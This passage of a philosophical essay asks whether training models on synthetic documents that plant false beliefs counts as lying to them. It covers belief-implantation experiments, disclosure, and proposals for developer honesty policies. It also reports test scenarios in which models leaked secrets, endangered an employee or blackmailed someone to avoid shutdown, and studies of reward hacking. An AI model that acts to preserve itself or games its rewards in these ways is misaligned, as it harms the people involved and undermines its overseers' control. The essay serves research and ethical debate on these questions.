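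The lack of any reply is the weakest part of this case. Listeners can't question a live radio broadcast and readers can't question a dead author, yet broadcasters and authors can lie. Marsili distinguishes what people are entitled to do to a speaker from what they are able to do. A prank caller using an isolated public phone can be sure that nobody will ever identify him, but he is still responsible for what he said, because people could rightly blame him for saying something false if they found out who he was.

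The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argued that anonymity weakens the assurance that assertions ordinarily carry, and others have concluded that anonymous posters on message boards hardly commit themselves to anything. Marsili replies that these posters are as committed as anyone else, but that readers have less reason to trust them because the posters have so little to lose. So the researchers can't defend themselves by pointing out that the model couldn't complain.

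The unreliability of web text doesn't settle the matter either, because a speaker can lie while offering very little assurance. Marsili gives an example in which Jamie has broken Chris's swimming trophy at a party. When Chris asks about it, Jamie says that Mel broke it, but adds that she herself was rather drunk and Chris shouldn't take her word for it. Jamie has disclaimed any promise, but she is still lying. This is a problem for Carson, who answered that a moderately strong assurance is enough for lying, but critics doubt that a promise can be moderately strong. Similarly, a historian who invents a source lies to her readers even if the public library that holds her book also holds novels, propaganda and books full of mistakes.

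This defence of the critic has a drawback. The historian, not the library, vouches for the truth of her book, by publishing it as history under her own name. If individual authors vouch for the works in a mixed collection, then Maureen Pratt or her newspaper would have to vouch for "Your oven is too cold", and neither exists.

The documents don't come with a warrant that they are true, so the critic has to look for one in the act of putting them into training.

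### Kulveit's trusted channel

In April 2025, Jan Kulveit made an argument of this kind in an online exchange with Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SDF. Kulveit objects to developers adding lies of their own during fine-tuning, but accepts that models will encounter other falsehoods. Pretraining text contains lies, spam and propaganda, users often give models misleading information, and developers can't realistically prevent either.

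On this argument, fine-tuning is different because developers choose the material carefully to guide the model towards the behaviour and knowledge they want. Along with system prompts, it may be the closest thing in current training to direct instruction. Using it to implant false beliefs therefore violates an implicit contract between trainer and model. Kulveit noted that AI models had written most of this passage while reflecting on the issue, and took this as a sign that current AI characters "want", in some sense, trusted channels of communication with their developers.

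Choosing a text can amount to vouching for it. A school that assigns a chemistry textbook vouches for the book in a way that the town library doesn't, even though the school didn't write it. If the head teacher knew that the book gave a dangerous method for diluting acid, parents could reasonably say that the school had assured them the book was sound.

But a school also assigns *Macbeth*, and a history teacher may hand out wartime propaganda. Pupils can tell from the timetable and the teacher which texts are meant to teach them facts. The cake documents come with no such guidance and reach the network in the same form as its pretraining data. Marks similarly said in the exchange that SDF uses documents resembling web text, outside any chat, and doesn't drill the chat persona in what to say. If a developer did have a special channel for instructing its models, SDF would bypass it.

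Kulveit's argument works better for system prompts. A system prompt is meant to give the model instructions and information, and the model can recognise it as such. If a developer writes in one that cakes bake at 450°F, Carson's phrase "context in which x thereby warrants the truth" describes the situation much more naturally than it describes a training corpus.

Evidence that the contract exists is also hard to find. Implicit agreements usually show in how people behave, and researchers don't behave as though they had promised models the truth. Marks acknowledged that researchers routinely tell models false things in the laboratory, for example that they need a maths problem solved so that they can rob a bank. Kulveit has good reasons for wanting a contract, among them that developers may one day need to make agreements with models that trust them. But neither these reasons nor AI models'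 apparent wish for a trusted channel shows that the contract is already in force.

Marks asked Kulveit whether it would be just as objectionable to mix the same documents into the model's original pretraining. If it wouldn't, researchers could escape the charge of lying by training on Maureen Pratt's article a few months earlier, with the same false claim and the same purpose. Few people who think SDF is lying would accept that. If it would be just as bad, then the wrong doesn't depend on the special status of fine-tuning. Kulveit distinguishes falsehoods that developers can't keep out from those they deliberately put in, and by that standard both cases would be wrong. The standard is reasonable, but it makes planting falsehoods wrong anywhere, whether or not the setting vouches for truth.

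There is no sharp line between pretraining and fine-tuning. Synthetic documents make up half of the text in a typical SDF run, Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed in their invented news stories at 5%, and a developer could add a few thousand synthetic documents to trillions of tokens of web text. This range is a problem for the compromise view that researchers give the model some warrant of truth in both settings, and a stronger one in fine-tuning. It would be odd if the warrant grew stronger as the proportion of false documents went up.

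Kulveit also said that SDF would feel different if researchers had presented it as a test of how well models withstand false information in fine-tuning, and many people would probably agree. But the documents and the channel would be the same, and a better motive doesn't cancel a guarantee. This suggests that the objection depends more on the purpose of the practice than on any promise.

### Negotiators and party members

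Some settings remove the warrant of truth that a statement would otherwise carry. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions and don't mind when others do the same. Each knows this about the other, and knows that the other knows it. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he isn't guaranteeing that it's true, so on Carson's first definition he isn't lying. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* gives a more everyday example, a seller who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept for his house, when he would take $80,000. This is a lie by the usual dictionary definitions, but the paper argues that such bluffing typically isn't.

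Sorensen and Sherwood disagree. Sorensen thinks the negotiator is telling a bald-faced lie, one that doesn't fool anybody and isn't meant to. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) argues that lying in business negotiations is no less wrong than lying elsewhere, and rejects consent and self-defence, among other defences.

Saul's example is a totalitarian state in which people have to praise the regime. Neither the speakers nor their hearers believe the praise, and everybody knows this. Saul finds it somewhat reasonable to say that these statements are no longer genuine lies, though she calls the case tricky because it isn't clear whether any warrant of truth remains.

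Neither example excuses the researchers. The warrant is cancelled in those examples because both sides know not to take the words at face value, but nobody has told the cake model this. Marks has suggested telling models that some of their training data is false, but ordinary SDF doesn't include this step.

Kulveit compared models trained this way to Soviet party members, who learned the facts in *Pravda* and repeated them when the occasion called for it, without necessarily believing them. If the cake model is like a reader of *Pravda*, it is more like a child in a remote village whose only newspaper is *Pravda* and who believes its harvest figures. The child doesn't know the figures are invented, so the editors can't defend them by saying that everyone knows.

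Yet the critic can't use this to establish a warrant either. The negotiators and the party members illustrate conditions under which speakers can lose a warrant, but they don't show that a warrant exists whenever those conditions are absent. *Pravda* lied to the child because it published the harvest figures as news under its own name, whereas the researchers haven't published "Your oven is too cold" under their own names.

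Making warrants depend on what the hearer knows creates a further difficulty. Carson objected that on Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying, a notoriously dishonest person can't lie to people who he knows distrust him, a result he called "very odd and unacceptable". Mahon replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. On either definition, an AI company that misled its models until they stopped trusting it could no longer lie to them. A critic who wants to protect models from dishonest developers should be wary of relying on such a definition.

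### Reliance without an invitation

The critic also argues from the model's reliance on its training text. Nearly all of its information about ovens came from training, and the researchers know this. If that reliance is reasonable and the researchers take advantage of it, it might be enough to create a warrant, even if they promised nothing.

Young children are the best comparison. Fallis considers an adult who tells very young children a tall tale and expects them to take it completely seriously. The adult thinks of it as a story, so he believes the norm against saying false things isn't in effect. Some people would still say he is lying. Fallis suggests that the definition of lying could include this case by requiring only that the speaker believe that his audience believes the norm is in effect.

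This would make the hearer's expectations count for more, but it still wouldn't cover the cake documents. The children think the adult is telling them about something that happened, whereas the researchers don't need or expect the model to have any view about whether a norm of honesty applies to Maureen Pratt's article.

Reliance does not create a guarantee by itself, even when it is reasonable. The people of Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by Kant's afternoon walk. If Kant had once gone out an hour late to make a neighbour miss a coach, the neighbour would have reasonably relied on the walk and could have complained of a dirty trick. But Kant would not have guaranteed the time to him just by going for a walk. He would have guaranteed it if he had told the neighbour to set his clock by the walk.

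On Carson's later account, to warrant a statement is to invite other people to trust and rely on it. Mahon, reviewing *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this puzzling in the case of a frightened witness who gives false testimony without wanting to deceive anyone. The witness seems to invite the jury to believe something he doesn't intend them to believe. The researchers, by contrast, intend the model to believe the claim but haven't invited it to.

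The model's dependence on its developers may still give them duties. Carson thinks that a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and keeps quiet about it deceives her client, because the client clearly expects her to mention it. Mahon doubts that this is always deception, but few people would deny that she has let her client down. She hasn't lied, though, because Carson says in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement or assertion, and she has made none. Similarly, a developer could owe its models honest training data and fail to provide it without lying.

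Whether the model's reliance is reasonable also depends on what it is relying on. It would be unreasonable to believe a claim just because it appears in a corpus full of propaganda and fiction. It is much more reasonable to believe one that appears in 40,000 seemingly unrelated newspapers, manuals and handouts, since they would be unlikely to agree unless the claim were true. If the model's reliance is reasonable, this apparent agreement makes it so. Fried contrasted belief on the evidence with belief on the faith of a statement, and the model's belief would be of the first kind, based on evidence the researchers have faked.

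Developers could create a real warrant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn to make more use of text with a tag that has proved reliable. Suppose a company put such a tag only on text its staff had checked, and told its models so. By tagging "Your oven is too cold", the company would then vouch for the article itself, and it wouldn't matter that Maureen Pratt doesn't exist.

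## How telling the model about false data would change matters

If a developer can create a warrant by tagging text it has checked, it can presumably cancel one by announcing that some of its text is false. In the April 2025 exchange with Kulveit, Sam Marks suggested that developers who use SDF on a model they mean to release should tell the model so, though they needn't say which of its beliefs are false. Wang and colleagues, who include Marks, recommend telling both the model and the public.

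Disclosure, in this sense, means informing a model that some of its training data is or may be deliberately false. (Newey used the same word for something else, a remark meant for a known eavesdropper as well as for the person on the line.)

### The virology professor

Marks compares the developer to a virology professor who announces on the first day of term that the course will include some false information, so that a student who tries to make a biological weapon with it is more likely to fail or set off an alarm. Marks expects that most people wouldn't find this much of a violation, and that the students would still trust the professor on matters the announcement didn't cover.

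Kulveit found this less reassuring. If fine-tuning is the channel a model has most reason to trust, a developer who admits to lying in it has told the model that even its best source may be unreliable. The model might then distrust everything, or reason in complicated and unstable ways about which messages are lies.

How much harm this doubt would do depends on what other sources the model has. The professor's students have other teachers and a library, so they can doubt one course and still learn the subject. But nearly everything a model knows about a subject such as viruses comes from data that its developer selected. A deployed model with web access can still look up a cake recipe, and Wang and colleagues think that a model working as an agent might gradually correct its implanted beliefs this way.

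The analogy also favors the critic by treating the researchers as if they addressed the model, which they could dispute. The professor teaches her students the false material herself, so without the announcement she would plainly be lying to them. If the announcement is enough to excuse her, it should be more than enough to excuse researchers who never address the model at all.

### Research models and production models

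Marks wouldn't require disclosure for models that stay in the laboratory. Developers run far fewer copies of a research model, so if models have preferences about what they believe, deceiving a research model violates fewer preferences. Developers also have less need for a research model to trust them, whereas they may one day want to offer a deployed model a bargain and have it believe that they will keep their side. Marks thought developers had already lost the trust of research models, since researchers tell them false things all the time.

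Kulveit doubted that anyone could keep production models and research models apart. Researchers who want to know how a model will behave in deployment make their experiments look as much like deployment as they can. If they disclose SDF only to production models, a model that can work out from this when it is in an experiment will give results that are harder to trust. If a model can't work this out, its distrust may carry over into real use. Kulveit added that, in an earlier experiment, some of Claude's written reasoning had already expressed suspicion that Anthropic was lying to it.

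Marks conceded much of this. A deployed model may well suspect that it is a research model under test, and it is risky to promise never to lie to deployed models while lying freely to closely related research models.

Marks's reasons concern how much damage the practice does, not whether the documents are lies. If it is a lie to tell a thousand people that cakes need 450°F, it is also a lie to tell one. Kulveit's objection to lying doesn't rest mainly on the listener's preferences, since Kulveit tries not to lie even to people who would rather hear a comfortable lie.

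### What a notice cancels

Suppose the cake documents did carry some warrant of truth, and the developer tells the model only that some of its training data is deliberately false. It isn't obvious that this disclosure cancels the warrant for Maureen Pratt's article.

The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has an entry on a fictitious photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel. Publishers of reference books sometimes plant an entry like this to catch anyone who copies them. If the editors had admitted in the preface that one entry was invented, readers could still have held them responsible for the accuracy of the others, and only someone misled by the Mountweazel entry would have had a weaker complaint than before. If the editors had admitted that half the entries were invented, they would hardly have vouched for any of them.

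The effect of a general notice therefore depends on what proportion of the data is false, which the notice doesn't specify. "Some of your data is false" is true of both a typical SDF run and a huge pretraining corpus with a few planted documents.

An author who writes in her preface that the book must contain mistakes still stands behind every sentence, because she doesn't know which ones are wrong. A developer who gives the model a general warning about false documents does know which ones are false. In that respect the developer is more like Jamie, whose disclaimer didn't stop her from lying about the broken trophy, and a critic could say that the warning doesn't stop the developer from lying either.

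A notice about one topic is clearer. In a sample wording that Marks put to Kulveit, the developer tells the model that it has inserted realistic but false virology textbooks into the pretraining data and hasn't intentionally made up any other misleading data. The developer thereby withdraws any warrant for virology and gives a new one for everything else, speaking in its own name and addressing the model directly.

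A careless developer could go wrong with that second part. If the same company had also planted the cake documents, its notice would be a lie on nearly any definition, provided that a model can be lied to, because the company would be knowingly telling the model something false and asking the model to rely on it. That conclusion doesn't depend on who speaks for Maureen Pratt.

It also matters when the model is told. The professor makes her announcement before she teaches anything, whereas Wang and colleagues recommend telling models after SDF training is over. If the baker tells her rival that cakes need 450°F and rings the next day to say that something she told him was false, she has still lied, though a late notice might stop the deception from continuing.

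If the documents never carried a warrant that their contents were true, a notice about false data has no warrant to cancel, so it doesn't change what kind of speech act the documents are. The notice may still be worth giving, because it treats the model more fairly and may help the model trust its developer later.

### Honesty strings and draft policies

*Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden's 2025 essay for Redwood Research, counts begging a model for its trust and then immediately betraying it among the worst kinds of deception. The essay proposes three rules for developers. They shouldn't deceive models about deals, such as an offer of payment for evidence that the model has goals its developers didn't intend. They should compensate models that are harmed by helping developers, especially if the developers had deceived the model about its choice. They should also pick a fixed string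 of characters and never lie to a model when that string is in its context.

The company would announce the string publicly so that models would learn about it in pretraining. It would also remove the string from user input so that no one else could use it, and train its models to distrust any other string offered for the same purpose.

The promise doesn't cover pretraining. People will discuss the string on internet forums, where they also write false things, and Finnveden thinks it is probably fine for a model to train on those pages. The SDF cake documents don't need this exception, because they don't contain the string and so wouldn't break the promise at any stage. If researchers pasted the string at the top of "Your oven is too cold" during fine-tuning, they would break the promise. They would also give the article the backing of a real speaker, which it otherwise lacks.

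Finnveden thinks a general warning can end the deception. Developers could tell a model that some of what it has seen about dangerous topics, or about its own circumstances, is false or misleading, without saying which parts. This would leave the model uncertain, and Finnveden "would no longer consider it deception". Developers would keep most of the benefit of using false data, partly because the most capable and dangerous models would probably guess that some of it was false even without the warning.

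The essay also covers false beliefs that developers produce without telling the model anything, for example by altering its internal activity. Finnveden would allow these only where the developer could have made the corresponding false statement. This rule sensibly avoids the main difficulty with SDF, because a company can apply it without first deciding whether a training document is a statement.

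Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. The company promises not to intentionally deceive a model with any statement inside honesty tags. Only designated administrators may use the tags. The company logs every use, and a compliance officer publishes a quarterly report. Because MAGMA means to use the tags rarely, a model shouldn't treat their absence as a sign of deception.

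The draft makes an exception for pretraining data, where false statements may appear between the tags. It makes another for when MAGMA has to test a model against every possible input and can't filter the tags out. MAGMA may then put false statements between the tags, but it must first train that model not to expect the truth.

The duties on training data mostly concern the policy itself. The pretraining team must try to include material about the tags, along with internal records of how staff use them, and must not filter out evidence that the company has broken its own rules. Nothing requires MAGMA to keep false claims about ovens out of the data or to tell the model that the data contains them.

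Forethought lists beliefs implanted by fine-tuning among its unresolved questions and says it is "very confused and uncertain" about them. Its tentative answer is that MAGMA should implant only beliefs that it could have told to a model unaware of the policy. MAGMA's main promise to such a model is not to make fake offers of cooperation. So implanting the cake belief would probably be allowed, but implanting a false belief that MAGMA pays models for confessing to misbehaviour would not. The draft's reasoning is that a model may be unable to think an inserted belief through in the normal way, and so can't take into account whether the belief came from text between honesty tags. This fits the finding that models trained with SDF answer as if from their own knowledge.

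No developer appears to have adopted a policy like this. Anthropic has made a looser commitment in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 about the character and values it wants the model to have. The company writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other considerations, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to stage for real. At the least, it hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it when it counts. This is an aim rather than a rule, so it would be hard to show that any batch of synthetic documents breached it.

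### Permission

Some philosophers define lying in a way that depends on the hearer's consent. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) that a falsehood is a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to judge freely, which speakers owe one another by a kind of tacit agreement. The hearer can give up that right. In one of Grotius's cases, which closely resembles disclosure, a man announces that he will say false things and the other person allows it.

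Disclosure tells the model that some of its training data is false, but it doesn't obtain the model's permission. The professor's students arguably give permission by staying in a course they are free to drop, whereas a model can't drop out of fine-tuning.

A developer could ask a model for permission before training it on false documents. Researchers could have asked Llama 3.3, which already had a chat persona before it was trained on the cake documents. But models often express discomfort when asked about being taught falsehoods, so many would presumably say no. If one said yes, that might only show that its developer had trained it to be agreeable. It is also unclear whether the persona can give permission on behalf of the network, or one copy on behalf of the others. Finnveden suggests telling some copies about the deception and giving them a chance to object or negotiate, but grants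 that a copy with one prompt may not be happy to be represented by a copy with a different prompt.

Grotius also accepted presumed consent, where the speaker can be sure that the hearer won't mind or will even be grateful, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a false story. A developer might argue that a well-meaning model would be glad to have the wrong recipe for a nerve agent, but that argument is harder to make for harmless information, such as the temperature for baking a cake.

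Grotius held that a falsehood told to small children or the insane isn't a lie, because they have no freedom of judgement to violate. This is awkward for a critic who says that models can't consent because they have no judgement of their own, since on Grotius's account nobody could lie to them either. It is just as awkward for a developer who relies on a model's permission but would have ignored its refusal.

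### Who delivers the notice

A model that understands a notice still has to decide whether to believe it. Forethought acknowledges in its draft that developers have in some way selected all the information a model has seen. The notice might arrive in a system prompt the developer wrote, in documents the developer chose, or even through SDF, which Anthropic already uses as one step in aligning Claude with its constitution.

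The better SDF works, the less a model can rely on such a notice. Researchers who can make a model believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F could presumably also make it believe that they have disclosed every falsehood in its training data.

Finnveden considered a cryptographic solution in which the model trusts only someone who can prove they hold a secret key, but knows of no scheme that a language model could check within its own computation. The model would have to rely on an outside tool, which the company could tamper with.

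Finnveden and Forethought put more hope in public commitments. If a company announces its policy, people will argue about it online, and their arguments will end up in later models' training data. A capable model might recognise that the arguments are genuine, or think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake them. But a company could fake them cheaply, since a whole SDF corpus costs less than $100. SDF also changed Llama's beliefs even when it could recognise the documents as machine-written, so a model that can spot fake arguments may still be influenced by them.

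Another advantage of public commitments is that employees and journalists can read them and object when the company breaks them, even though the model can't check whether its developer has told it the truth. Forethought's draft encourages staff to report violations and promises not to retaliate.

### Models that researchers have told

Researchers have tried several forms of disclosure, usually to test how robust an implanted belief is. Wang and colleagues told a model that its developers had just fine-tuned it on something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. They then showed it descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. The warning lowered its belief in the false one only slightly.

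They also put the true universe context in the system prompt. The model then mostly chose the true answer in two-option multiple-choice questions, but its belief in the false claims fell much less when it answered open questions or compared the true and false worlds at length.

A general warning might help more if the model could work out which belief it referred to. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes could. But they mentioned the implanted claim about as often when told that the new information was true, so training had probably just made them likely to bring up the subject. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and the marker to the top of each document almost entirely removed the ability.

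Other kinds of questioning worked better. A second model that didn't know the claim either could often help the first find it in a four-turn conversation. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs was often enough, because the synthetic documents had described their claims as surprising so many times.

In the experiment closest to the professor's first-day announcement, Slocum and colleagues told a model about SDF before using it. They took Anthropic's blog post about the method, removed references to the claims they planned to test, and trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post. After they trained it on the false documents, it believed the claims as firmly as a model that had never seen the post. Putting the post in the system prompt of a model that already had the false beliefs also made no difference.

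Next, the researchers added labels to the documents. In one version, every document began with a statement that someone had "inserted [it] into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In another, a longer preamble also pointed out which parts were false. In a third, the label described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". When asked, models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet after training on them, models believed the more plausible claims about as firmly as they did without the labels. The labels weakened belief only in egregious claims, such as the one about cakes.

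This result is odd if SDF involves lying to the model. A researcher who prints "this is false" at the top of every document doesn't warrant that its contents are true, so she isn't lying under any definition that requires a warrant, and it would be strange to accuse her of lying to anybody. Yet for most claims, the model would still end up with the same false belief, so SDF doesn't seem to rely on an assurance of truth.

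Slocum and colleagues found one kind of warning that worked. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt set out the false universe context, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document weakened the beliefs but didn't reliably prevent them. The researchers suggest that a model playing a part can limit what it learns to that part, leaving its ordinary beliefs unchanged.

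Most of these experiments used Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and much more capable models may make better use of a warning. But the results count against Finnveden's view that a general warning ends the deception, because that view assumes the warning leaves the model uncertain. The professor's students would presumably check a fact before relying on it, whereas the models in these experiments mostly behaved as if they had not been warned.

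A developer could try to train a model to act on such warnings, for example by implanting a hundred false claims, teaching the model to recognise fifty of them as false, and testing whether it then doubts the other fifty. This might make disclosure work, but it would also undo the implanted beliefs. That is acceptable if the aim is only to make a model unsure how to build a weapon, but not if the experiment requires a model that really believes 450°F is right.

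## Training documents that developers mean sincerely

Developers also train models on synthetic documents whose message they believe, using the same method as for false ones. The critic can therefore also argue that if developers can tell a model something true through a document, it is hard to see why they tell it nothing when the document is false.

### Cheese, shutdown and blackmail

Some developers write a long description of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. They usually teach it through alignment fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations where the assistant behaves as described. These examples often don't explain why the assistant behaves that way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification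 and the reasons behind it.

In their first test of this, the researchers wrote two specifications for a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One explained the preference by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents favored cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

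Another specification, on self-preservation, explains how fear of termination can distort a model's judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on the documents and then on example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations alone, even with written reasoning included, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

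Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. The self-preservation result held but was fragile. When they replaced 2% of the example conversations with contrary ones, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't trained on the documents. The cheese effect was small and inconsistent across six models.

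These specifications came from the researchers, not from the models' developers, Meta and Alibaba. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of a developer conveying its own wishes. It describes training Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution. In the main test, the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training on a large corpus of constitution documents and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment with smaller models, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good responses.

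Kutasov and colleagues also print their instructions to the generator, which show what it was allowed to make up. The generator is given the full constitution and writes documents such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It must not fabricate anything about what the constitution contains, and it should leave out dates, authors' names and experts with credentials. It may mention invented people but shouldn't name them outside fiction, a rule that would have excluded Maureen Pratt. Some documents should criticise the constitution. The documents discuss Claude from the outside, and they may quote things Claude never said, provided the words fit the constitution. They may also pose as blog posts from Anthropic.

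The settings and quotations are therefore often invented, while the account of what Anthropic wants is supposed to be accurate.

### The argument from parity

The critic can now argue as follows:

1. The constitution documents tell Claude how Anthropic wants it to behave.
2. So a developer can assert something to a model by training it on documents.
3. The cake researchers trained their model on documents in the same way.
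4. Whether someone asserts a claim doesn't depend on whether they believe it.
5. So the cake researchers asserted to their model that cakes bake at 450°F, and since they believed this was false, they lied.

The fourth step is right. Profumo asserted that there had been no impropriety just as fully as an honest minister would have, which is why his statement was a lie.

The third point is also right about how the training works. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used one pipeline to make two opposed corpora. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Claude never does this in the first corpus and always does it when it can in the second. A small Claude model reward hacked in 4.1% of test responses before training on either corpus, 2.9% after training on the first and 7.2% after training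 on the second. Anthropic presumably wants Claude to behave as it does in the first corpus, but the training program worked the same way on both.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can do different things through the same channel. The baker's rival might get a letter from the bank and the baker's fake magazine page through the same letterbox, but only the bank has told the rival something, while the baker has planted something. To reach the conclusion, the critic has to show that the cake researchers were doing the same thing with their documents as Anthropic was with its own, except that Anthropic believed what its documents said.

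### Shaping without telling

A defender of SDF can also reject the first step and say that developers don't tell a model anything by training it on either corpus. Parents who fill a child's shelves with books about brave children are sincerely trying to make her brave, but they haven't told her to be brave.

The stories support this reply. Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about well-behaved AIs were enough to reduce misconduct noticeably. According to their instructions, a science fiction story shouldn't even mention that the constitution exists. The most effective of the other documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a school report. If Claude were taking Anthropic's word for what Anthropic wants, one might expect a plain statement of those wishes to work at least as well as these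 documents.

Stories about AIs don't always have this effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. After reasoning training, the two copies scored about the same on most of the realistic tests, and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on one. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent. That would be a strange effect for assertions to have, since opposite assertions don't usually persuade people of the same thing.

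The documents also aren't addressed to the model. Baines and colleagues generated a corpus about an invented charter that AI clerks follow when they assign crews to trading ships. They told the generator to write for a human audience and added, "Do not address the reader as a model." Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". These models seem to have learned about Claude partly as someone else, the way a reader learns about a stranger from the newspaper, whereas a child whose parents tell her "we want you to be honest" knows that they mean her.

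Other results make "shaping" sound too crude. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini already had certain good traits. Their early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a model that followed the charter in 90% of the cases where a cheaper crew was available. When they changed 164 of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour the cheaper crew, it followed the charter in only 13% of those cases but still endorsed it in conversation about as often. These models had evidently picked up information, even though it didn't reliably guide their conduct. But people also pick up information from planted evidence and overheard remarks, so it doesn't follow that anyone had told the models anything.

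This reply limits what developers can consistently say. If a company says it has explained its reasons to its model, but has only trained the model on documents like these, it has accepted the critic's first step. It then can't defend its false documents by saying that training merely adjusts weights. It could avoid the inconsistency by also giving its reasons somewhere that plainly counts as speaking to the model, such as a system prompt.

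### Willingness to say it openly

Perhaps the two corpora differ because Anthropic would repeat its message to Claude in conversation, while the cake researchers would not stand behind the 450°F claim. Anthropic has published the constitution under its own name, and people could hold it to account if it wanted something else. Forethought's honesty tags would give a developer a formal way to repeat such a message.

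The test has to be whether the developer accepts responsibility for the claim, not whether it believes it. If the test required belief, no lie could pass, and we would have to excuse every liar. Profumo passes because he accepted responsibility for what he said, which the cake researchers don't do.

A person's willingness to repeat a claim still doesn't show that they have already made it. Suppose Maureen Pratt's article had recommended 350°F. The researchers would agree with it and would say the same to anyone who asked. But Pratt would still be fictional, and the researchers wouldn't have put their names to her article just by agreeing with it. So this reply explains why the constitution documents feel more like communication than the cake documents do, but it doesn't establish that they are assertions to Claude.

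A better reason to put the constitution documents closer to telling comes from Faulkner's definition, on which telling works through the hearer's recognition of what the speaker wants. The cake researchers' plan doesn't need the model to recognise what they want. But many constitution documents are about what Anthropic wants, and Anthropic has no reason to hide from Claude that it wants Claude to know this. A model that recognised why the documents were written might reasonably take the constitution documents more seriously, but it would have a reason to doubt the cake documents. Even so, Anthropic would presumably be content if Claude became honest without ever thinking about who had wanted it to.

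### True messages in invented reports

Many of these documents mix things the developer believes with things the generator made up. Take an imaginary piece from a newsletter for hospital pharmacists, of a kind that Kutasov and colleagues' instructions would allow:

| Sentence | Status | Does Anthropic stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| "A pharmacist on the night shift asked Claude to backdate a stock record." | Invented | No |
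| "Claude refused, and offered to help her report the missing stock." | Invented | No, though it approves of the conduct |
| "Anthropic wants Claude to be honest even when a lie would be easier." | True | Yes |
| "Claude does not falsify records." | May be false when the generator writes it | Only as an aim |

The third sentence can be an assertion even though its setting is invented. Searle held that novelists only pretend to assert most of what they write, but he thought Tolstoy was seriously asserting the opening claim of *Anna Karenina*, that happy families are all alike. Unlike Tolstoy, however, Anthropic isn't named as the author. Anthropic is committed to the sentence's claim about honesty because it has made the same claim elsewhere, and it would be just as committed if the newsletter had never existed.

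The newsletter's last sentence is more awkward because, like some of the documents that Kutasov and colleagues tested, it describes what Claude is like rather than what Anthropic wants. Before this training, their model chose blackmail in 65% of tests, so a document saying that Claude never threatens people would have been false of it. The training is supposed to make such sentences true. A football coach does something similar when he tells a team that has just given up two matches in a row, "We don't give up." Hardly anyone would call him a liar, because the players understand that he is setting a standard. The newsletter, however, presents its sentence as an ordinary observation about Claude. If that sentence counts as a statement by Anthropic to the model, even a well-meant corpus may contain untruthful statements.

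A document can also present a false message in a real setting, the reverse of the newsletter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming more generally misaligned when it later learned to reward hack. The model endorsed the message when asked, but after learning to reward hack it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. One document opens with a real event from 2016, when OpenAI published a video of an AI agent driving a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It then falsely reports that finding such loopholes became the foundation of a highly successful approach to making AI trustworthy. The researchers could sincerely assert the story about the boat, but the document's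 message depends on the invented history.

For a critic using the parity argument, the strongest candidates are statements about the developer in a document that poses as the developer's own blog post. If Anthropic has such a post generated and trains Claude on it, the principal is a real company, which is also the one using the text. If the post contains the true statement that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, there is a fair case that Anthropic has asserted this, although it is still doubtful that Claude is the addressee.

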